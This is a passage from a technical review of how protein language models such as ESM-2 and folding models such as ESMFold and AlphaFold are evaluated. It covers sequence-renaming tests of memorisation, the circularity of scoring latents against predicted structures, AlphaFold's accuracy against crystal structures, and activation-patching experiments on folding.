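MSA Transformer is a language model that reads an alignment, and AMPLIFY is a single-sequence model trained on different data from ESM-2. Larger versions of ESM-2 did no better with random renaming. On ubiquitin, a small human protein, ESM-2's contact precision fell from 0.737 to 0.053, while the covariance method's stayed at 0.316.

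The number of changed letters doesn't explain the failure. In cytochrome c, renaming amino acids within groups of similar ones changed 76 of 104 positions, and ESM-2 kept 35 to 37 of its 52 top pairs. With random substitutions at the same 76 positions, it kept at most one of those pairs.

It is much harder to tell whether the failure reflects memorised sequences or just unfamiliar input. Batra and Keluskar measured unfamiliarity by the drop in the probability that ESM-2 assigns to the sequence. When they renamed amino-acid types at random, this drop levelled off after six types had changed, but the overlap in contacts kept falling. When they renamed types only within groups of similar amino acids, the sequences became steadily less probable but kept most of their contacts. They conclude that unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failure.

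A weakness of that argument is that, by their formula, ESM-2 receives each residue as input while scoring it and can partly copy it. The probability may then level off even as the sequence becomes less like the model's training data.

The comparison is also uneven, because a coevolution method fits new parameters to a whole renamed alignment, while ESM-2 gets one renamed sequence and keeps its old weights. Even if ESM-2 had stored perfect coevolution statistics for every family, including the rule that lysine at position 20 goes with glutamate at position 75, it would still fail, because nothing in a single sequence indicates that tryptophan now stands for lysine. This objection applies less to MSA Transformer, which takes the renamed alignment as input, but its weights also come from training on the natural alphabet.

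The results don't fit well with memorisation of exact sequences. Renaming ubiquitin's amino acids within groups of similar ones changed 64 of its 76 residues, yet ESM-2 kept about two-thirds of the top pairs. A model that looked up a stored copy of the sequence would have had only 12 unchanged residues to match. The results suggest that ESM-2 relies on chemical patterns instead, though not for every protein. In a small domain of protein G, the same kind of renaming left only 7% of the top pairs.

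Batra and Keluskar tested at most nine short proteins per model and say that their experiments do not identify the cause. Retraining ESM-2 on a corpus with one fixed renaming would not identify it either. The learning problem would be identical apart from the names, so the new model should do as well on renamed proteins as the original does on natural ones. It would be better to train a model on many different renamings and test it on a new one, with enough related sequences for it to infer the pattern.

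A model could pass the test without having learned coevolution. The imaginary model with random vectors for six-residue segments passes because identical segments remain identical after renaming.

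## Predicted structures as ground truth

The controls so far test whether something other than structure could explain a match, but they depend on the structural labels being correct. Many studies compute those labels from AlphaFold or ESMFold predictions, because most known proteins have no solved structure. If the predictor uses the same evidence as the model under study, or makes the same errors, a latent can match a label at residues where both are wrong.

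### Four kinds of dependence

ESMFold builds its coordinates from ESM-2's activations, so scoring ESM-2's latents against ESMFold structures compares them with labels derived from the same activations. If ESM-2's activations on a ten-residue loop resemble those of a helix, a helix latent fires on all ten residues, ESMFold builds a helix from the same activations, and DSSP labels it as one. All ten residues then count as hits for the latent, though they would count as errors against a solved structure.

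Results from Liu and colleagues show how different the two references can be. They used latents from the last block of ESMFold's folding layers to predict the model's confidence in each residue (pLDDT) and the accuracy of its structure against a reference. The latents predicted confidence better than accuracy, with an R² of 0.84 compared with 0.60, though part of the gap may arise because measured accuracy is noisier.

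Liu and colleagues also ran a disulfide latent on human proteins without functional-site annotations. Of the 1,121 cysteines it flagged, 594 had a partner within 6.5 Å in the predicted fold. That fold probably came from ESMFold, in which case these 594 matches are weak evidence of real bonds, because the latent and the coordinates come from the same network. This kind of dependence is the most serious of the four, since any error in the activations can pass into the label.

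AlphaFold and ESM-2 use much of the same evolutionary evidence, although AlphaFold does not use ESM-2's activations. AlphaFold takes an alignment of related sequences as input, and ESM-2 was trained on many of those sequences. When two residues coevolve because they touch across the interface between two copies of a protein, an attention head may link them and AlphaFold may place them too close together within one chain. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review from Google DeepMind (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), reports that AlphaFold tends to ignore a structural template when the alignment has a strong signal. Its labels can therefore follow the alignment even when it also has a structure as input.

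This dependence is usually milder, because AlphaFold also learned from solved structures and ESM-2 did not. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe an experiment in which AlphaFold was given a series of rough candidate structures but no alignment. Its confidence in the candidates tracked their closeness to the true structure, with an average rank correlation of 0.925. AlphaFold has evidently learned something about which shapes suit a sequence, and it can use this without an alignment.

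A model can also learn AlphaFold's errors during training. ESMFold's developers trained its folding layers on AlphaFold 2 predictions as well as solved structures. ESM3, a later model that handles both sequence and structure, also learned from large numbers of predicted structures. Training rewards such models for reproducing AlphaFold's predictions, mistakes included. If AlphaFold regularly turns a certain kind of loop into a helix, a latent in ESMFold's folding layers may match the wrong label every time. Liu and colleagues took secondary structure and accessible area from AlphaFold structures when they had a language model name ESMFold's latents, so some names could reflect such errors. The risk depends on how regular the errors are, because a mistake in a single protein is hard to learn. ESM-2 avoids this problem because it trained only on sequences.

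Even when every remaining label is correct, filtering by pLDDT tends to favor the protein families that ESM-2 has usually learned best, because AlphaFold also tends to be more confident about families with many known sequences. In a made-up example, half the helix residues are in well-sampled families, where a latent has a recall of 0.80, and half are in poorly sampled ones, where its recall is 0.40. Its overall recall is 0.60. If a pLDDT cutoff of 90 keeps 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, overall recall rises to 0.76.

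Liu and colleagues saw a similar difference with ESMFold's own pLDDT. For functional sites in proteins linked to brain disease, AUROC was 0.78 to 0.90 where ESMFold was confident. It fell to between 0.58 and 0.67 in the low-confidence regions of disordered proteins such as α-synuclein.

A filtered score is valid for the residues that passed the filter, but it is a mistake to apply it to all proteins. The filter can exclude a large share of residues. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaFold has very high confidence in 73% of residues in the bacterium *E. coli* but only 36% in humans.

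### The argument for circularity and the reply

For AlphaFold labels and a model like ESM-2, the charge of circularity has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AlphaFold computes the labels largely from the sequences of related proteins.
2. The scored model learned from many of the same sequences.
3. Some patterns in those sequences suggest a contact or a helix that the real protein lacks.
4. Both models follow these patterns, so their errors tend to fall on the same residues.
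5. A latent can therefore match a label because of a shared error, and a high score does not show that it tracks the real structure.

Premises 1 and 2 are broadly true. Premise 3 is true of some proteins, such as those whose coevolution comes from contacts between chains. Premise 4 is a testable empirical claim. Even if all four hold, they cast doubt only on the labels that are wrong.

Replacing experimental labels with predicted ones can change a latent's score only where the predictions are wrong. If AlphaFold and a crystal structure both place residue 40 in a helix, a latent that fires there gets the same credit with either label, even though AlphaFold used an alignment to make its prediction.

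This reply leads to a bound. Let fᵢ be 1 where the latent fires on residue i and 0 elsewhere. Its accuracy against a set of labels y is

A(y) = (1/N) Σ 1[fᵢ = yᵢ],

where N is the number of residues. At a residue where the predicted and true labels agree, the latent gets the same credit under both. Where they disagree, it matches exactly one of them. If the labels disagree on a share ε of residues, and the latent matches the predicted label on a share s of those, then

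A(predicted) − A(true) = εs − ε(1 − s) = ε(2s − 1).

Since s lies between 0 and 1, the two accuracies can differ by at most ε. Suppose the predicted and true helix labels disagree on 4% of residues, and a latent has an accuracy of 0.85 against the predicted labels. Its accuracy against the true labels is then between 0.81 and 0.89, even if the latent shares all of AlphaFold's errors.

The formula also shows what circularity adds to ordinary label noise. With yes-or-no labels, a latent that matches a wrong predicted label is wrong about the true label, so if its errors are independent of AlphaFold's, s equals its error rate. For a latent that is wrong on 15% of residues, s is 0.15 and the difference is −0.7ε, so AlphaFold's errors make the latent look slightly less accurate than it is. Shared errors raise s above the latent's error rate, and once s exceeds 0.5, the predicted labels make the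 latent look more accurate than it is.

### Why the bound is weak for contacts

When a label is rare, the number of errors can be large relative to the number of positives even if the disagreement rate ε is small. Suppose 100 of 10,000 residue pairs (1%) are true contacts, and the predicted contact map is wrong on 50 pairs. Then ε is only 0.5%, but there are half as many errors as true contacts.

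An attention head that exactly reproduces the predicted map gets a perfect score against it. Its score against the true contacts depends on what kind of errors the 50 are, as the next table shows.

| Errors in the predicted map | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 contacts missing, 25 false ones added | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50 false contacts added | 0.995 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
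| 50 contacts missing | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Accuracy drops by 0.005, the maximum under the bound, while F1 drops by 0.20 to 0.33. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a head that picked no pairs would score 0.99.

If the two sets of labels disagree on d of a head's top K pairs, switching between them changes the head's precision by at most d/K. A 200-residue chain has 18,915 pairs at separation 6 or more, so a disagreement rate of 0.5% means about 95 pairs. If all 95 are among the head's top 200, precision at L can change by up to 0.47. Precision at L/5 uses only 40 pairs, and the labels could disagree on all of them, so the bound doesn't limit the change.

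A study that relies on predicted contacts should therefore report how often contact labels from predicted and experimentally solved structures differ among the residue pairs a head picks, rather than among all pairs. The likely rate depends on where AlphaFold's errors fall.

### How accurate AlphaFold's structures are

Terwilliger and colleagues superimposed AlphaFold predictions on solved crystal structures of the same proteins and measured how far apart the matching Cα atoms were.

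| pLDDT | Median error | Residues with an error over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Two crystal structures of the same protein also differ, because molecules pack differently in different crystals. Terwilliger and colleagues found a median difference of 0.3 Å across 926 pairs of high-resolution structures. AlphaFold's most confident residues therefore differ from a crystal structure about twice as much as a second crystal structure would.

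These errors do not always produce wrong labels. If AlphaFold places a whole domain 3 Å from its true position, every residue in the domain counts as an error over 2 Å, but the helices and contacts inside it are unchanged. Terwilliger and colleagues separated such large-scale errors from local ones by smoothly warping each prediction towards the solved structure. Before warping, the median deviation over a whole chain was 1.0 Å, compared with 0.6 Å for pairs of crystals. After warping, it was 0.4 Å for both. Much of AlphaFold's extra error is therefore a gradual distortion or a shift of whole domains.

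For contact labels, distances between residues matter more than absolute positions. In regions with a pLDDT above 70, AlphaFold's distances differed from the solved ones by a median of 0.1 Å for atoms 4 to 8 Å apart, about as much as distances differ between two crystals. If every distance near the 8 Å cutoff grew or shrank at random by 0.1 Å, and residues filled space evenly, about 4 labels would change for every 100 contacts. The real number is probably higher, because a few large errors raise the average above the median. Still, this is far below the 50 in the example above, so the reply works well for contacts within a confidently predicted domain.

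Predicted structures are a weaker ground truth for contacts between domains, because one misplaced domain can make all of those contacts wrong. At two contacts per residue, a two-domain protein with 300 residues has 600 contacts, of which perhaps 30 are between the domains. If all 30 were wrong, a general contact head would lose at most 5% of its true contacts, but the score of a head that specialises in contacts between domains would be meaningless.

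Predicted side chains are less reliable than the predicted backbone. Terwilliger and colleagues excluded backbone errors by moving each predicted side chain onto the solved backbone before comparing the atoms.

| Side chains | AlphaFold against a crystal | One crystal against another |
|---|---|---|
| Different by at least 1.5 Å | 20% | 6% |
| Clearly incompatible with the experimental data | 7% | 2% |

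The AlphaFold figures cover residues with a pLDDT of at least 70. The second row is a lower estimate of the real errors, since some differences fall where the data are too unclear to tell whether the prediction is wrong.

These errors matter most for binding pockets and heavy-atom contacts. If each side chain independently has a 20% chance of differing from the crystal, a pocket of ten residues has only an 11% chance of matching the crystal at all ten. For two crystal structures, the chance is 54%. AlphaFold is apparently no more accurate at functionally important residues. Of 733 residues that the papers on these structures mention by name, 53 had side chains clearly incompatible with the data, again 7%.

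AlphaFold can predict the wrong backbone with high confidence. In entry 7s5l, its prediction for residues 137 to 142 has a pLDDT above 90 but fits the experimental data poorly, while the deposited structure fits closely.

The proteins in this comparison may be harder to predict than average. According to Kovalevskiy and colleagues, the 215 structures came from experimental phasing, a laborious method that crystallographers mostly use when no similar structure is available. By contrast, Terwilliger and colleagues built the density maps for their side-chain test using AlphaFold but not the deposited structures, so any bias in the maps would favour AlphaFold. This makes the mismatches more convincing.

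### The check on seven proteins

Setlur and colleagues score how well backbone geometry predicts where a latent in ESM-2 fires. They acknowledge that using AlphaFold geometry to explain ESM-2's latents could be circular. To test this, they repeated their analysis on seven proteins with crystal structures, using one latent per protein.

| PDB entry | Distance between the two structures | Firing residues | PR-AUC, AlphaFold | PR-AUC, crystal |
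|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2g8s | 0.13 Å | 182 | 0.974 | 0.965 |
| 5zug | 0.30 Å | 16 | 0.725 | 0.694 |
| 4d79 | 0.43 Å | 17 | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| 3dmy | 0.44 Å | 50 | 0.492 | 0.500 |
| 5oc0 | 0.44 Å | 39 | 0.987 | 0.960 |
| 9hs1 | 1.51 Å | 28 | 0.488 | 0.516 |
| 5h9f | 4.96 Å | 12 | 0.302 | 0.283 |

The largest change in PR-AUC is 0.031, and Setlur and colleagues conclude that their results are not due to AlphaFold's models. But in the first five rows the two structures are at most 0.44 Å apart, so their geometric descriptors could hardly differ, and the scores would be similar whether or not ESM-2 and AlphaFold share errors.

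The check does rule out the simpler problem of a classifier relying on any small regularities that AlphaFold's coordinates have and real structures lack. If it had, its scores would have dropped on crystal coordinates even where the overall shapes matched, and they did not.

Only the last two proteins provide much evidence about shared errors. For 9hs1, the crystal gives the higher score, the opposite of what circularity predicts. For 5h9f, the crystal gives a slightly lower score, but the score was already low and depends on 12 residues. A deviation of 4.96 Å may also come mostly from domains in different positions, which would barely affect descriptors that cover 21 neighbouring residues. AlphaFold's coordinates score higher for five of the seven proteins. If neither source had an advantage, a split at least that favourable to AlphaFold would occur about 23% of the time.

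Setlur and colleagues list the PDB entries but not their release dates, which matter because AlphaFold may have trained on those structures. If it did, a close match shows only that it can reproduce its training data. A stronger check would use proteins whose crystal structures were released after AlphaFold's training cutoff and clearly differ from the predictions.

### Tests that separate prediction from experiment

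The simplest way to remove the dependence is to use labels from experimentally solved structures that neither model could have learned from. Each protein's structure must be newer than those that trained the predictor, and its sequence must be newer than those that trained the scored model. Close relatives of older entries must also be excluded. Thorstenson's test of ESM-2's contact heads on 29 new proteins comes close to this standard. The best single head had a precision of 0.396, well below its score on older proteins but far above chance. Because the labels came from experiments, errors shared with AlphaFold cannot explain the result.

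Parsan and colleagues measured an average backbone error of 3.1 Å for ESMFold on 17 proteins that its developers had held out of training. Labels from ESMFold may therefore contain substantial errors on new proteins, especially since these 17 were selected partly based on prediction quality.

Designed proteins offer another test because they have no evolutionary history, so coevolution can't produce the same error in both models. However, many designers use AlphaFold. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe designs made by altering random sequences until AlphaFold predicted a structure with high confidence. Other projects build only the designs that pass a filter based on AlphaFold's predicted errors. AlphaFold gets most proteins selected in these ways right, so labels from their predicted and solved structures will rarely differ. The test needs designs chosen without a structure predictor.

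Orphan proteins, which are natural proteins without known relatives, avoid that selection effect. AlphaFold has little evolutionary evidence for these proteins and is more likely to be wrong about them, so experimentally solved structures are essential. The metagenomic families that Setlur and colleagues used are not a substitute, because their structures are also predictions.

Fold-switching proteins can adopt two different folds with the same sequence, so a residue may be in a helix in one solved structure and in a strand in the other. AlphaFold is designed to predict one structure per sequence, so its labels usually describe only one of the two folds. A latent also has only one value per residue, because ESM-2's only input is the sequence. It is therefore useful to compare a helix latent with a strand latent on the residues that switch. If only the latent that matches AlphaFold's fold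 fires, ESM-2 and AlphaFold may be biased toward the same fold. If both fire, ESM-2 represents information that the AlphaFold label leaves out.

Kovalevskiy and colleagues note that researchers can often get AlphaFold to predict a second structure by giving it an alignment with fewer sequences or only one cluster of sequences. If the labels change with the alignment, a scorer can check which set of labels the latent matches.

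The most direct test is to score only the residues where prediction and experiment disagree, because this measures s. Suppose the two disagree on 500 of 10,000 residues, and a latent matches AlphaFold on 350 of the 500. Then s is 0.70, ε is 0.05, and the latent's accuracy is only 0.02 higher against the predicted labels than against the experimental ones. But if the latent is normally wrong on only 15% of residues, an s of 0.70 would be a clear sign that the latent and AlphaFold tend to differ from the crystal structure in the same way.

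A disagreement between AlphaFold and a solved structure might not mean that AlphaFold is wrong. Crystal packing can bend a loop, and some deposited structures contain mistakes. In one example from Kovalevskiy and colleagues, the residues in a deposited electron-microscopy structure appear to be shifted along the chain, and a version rebuilt with AlphaFold's help fits the data well. The test should therefore keep only residues where the experimental data clearly support the solved structure. Only about a third of the differences in the side-chain results were clear-cut, so this filter could remove most of the disagreements. The test would need a large set of proteins to have enough disagreements left.

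### Solved structures that relied on predictions

Labels from the PDB can depend on AlphaFold. In X-ray crystallography, the detector records the strength of the scattered waves but not their phases, and crystallographers need both to compute an electron density map. They often estimate the phases from a similar structure, a method called molecular replacement. According to *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold*, an AlphaFold prediction can now serve as that starting structure, even for proteins without a known relative in the PDB. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* presents a tool that automates the process, alternating between prediction and rebuilding the atomic model from the crystallographic data.

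Kovalevskiy and colleagues counted about 850 PDB entries that were associated with a paper that used AlphaFold by January 2023. More than 60% of these entries came from electron microscopy. The 850 entries are only about 0.3% of today's archive, and some of the papers may have used AlphaFold for something other than building the structure. But the count is more than three years old, and the share among new entries is probably much higher.

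Resolution mainly determines whether such an entry is a safe source of labels. With detailed data, researchers can see and correct errors in the starting model. In entry 7vgm, at a resolution of 2.3 Å, the density map is inconsistent with several of AlphaFold's side chains, even though Terwilliger and colleagues used AlphaFold to compute the map. When the data are coarse, most of the detail comes from the prediction. Researchers built a model of the nuclear pore complex, a very large assembly that controls traffic into the cell nucleus, by fitting AlphaFold models into maps with resolutions of 12 to 23 Å. These maps can show where each protein sits but not which residues touch, so a contact label from such a model is effectively an AlphaFold label.

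This complicates the advice to use new entries, because structures released after AlphaFold's training cutoff are the least likely to have leaked into its training but also the most likely to have been solved using its predictions. High-resolution entries solved by experimental phasing, like the 215 described above, mostly avoid both problems because their phases did not come from a predicted model.

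### When the model's own output is the right reference

The predicted structure is the right thing to measure when the question is how a folding model works, rather than what a protein looks like. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied the folding models ESMFold, OpenFold (a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2) and Boltz-1 (which resembles AlphaFold 3). They looked for the internal values that determine whether a model folds part of a chain into two helices or a beta hairpin, which is two neighbouring strands joined by a tight turn.

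Their main method was activation patching. They ran a donor protein with a hairpin through the model, saved the model's internal vectors for the hairpin, and copied them into a target protein at a region that normally forms two helices. They also did the reverse. They then used DSSP to label the structure the model predicted for the altered target. To count as a hairpin, a region needed two consecutive strands of at least two residues each, with no more than five residues between them.

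Copying the vectors for residues and for pairs of residues in every block produced the donor's shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 trials. For the successful cases, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues then copied one kind of vector in one block at a time. In ESMFold, residue vectors worked best at the first block, where they succeeded about 40% of the time, and had little effect after the first eight. Pair vectors began to work around block 25 and peaked near block 35. The pattern was similar in the other two models, although pair vectors worked over a wider range of blocks in Boltz-1.

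No experiment could have supplied the labels for this study. The altered target keeps its original sequence and only the model's internal values change, so there is no corresponding protein to crystallise. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues tried to find sequences that would fold into the altered structures, but their method found none. The structures also had low pLDDT. That would be a serious problem for a claim about proteins, but it does not undermine the claim that these vectors control ESMFold's output. The study did use solved structures for the donor and target proteins, which came from the PDB.

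In another experiment, they changed the models' internal representation of electric charge. They found a direction in the residue vectors that separates positive from negative amino acids, then shifted the vectors of one helix towards positive and those of its neighbour towards negative. In all three models, this turned some of the helix pairs into hairpins. Shifting both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge moved them about 10 Å further apart in ESMFold. These results show that the models use charge roughly as a chemist would expect, but they do not measure how strongly charge affects folding in a real protein.

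The meaning of some results depends on the reference structures. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the distance between residues from the pair vectors, with an R² of about 0.9 in the later blocks of all three models, but they do not specify whether the distances came from predicted or solved structures. Either way, the result shows that the pair vectors already contain the shape the model is about to build. If the distances came from solved structures, it also shows that this shape is largely correct.

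Agreement between models needs similarly careful interpretation. Pair vectors from OpenFold, after a linear conversion, produced hairpins in ESMFold in up to 15% of trials, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own vectors and 10% for Boltz-1's. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues interpret this as different models arriving at a common representation of structure. Shared training data could also contribute, since all three models were trained on many of the same solved structures and ESMFold was also trained on AlphaFold's predictions.

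The same distinction applies to Parsan and colleagues' steering experiment on myoglobin. The surface area of ESMFold's predicted structure is the right measure of whether the latent affects ESMFold, but showing that the latent tracks burial in real proteins requires solvent accessibility computed from solved structures.
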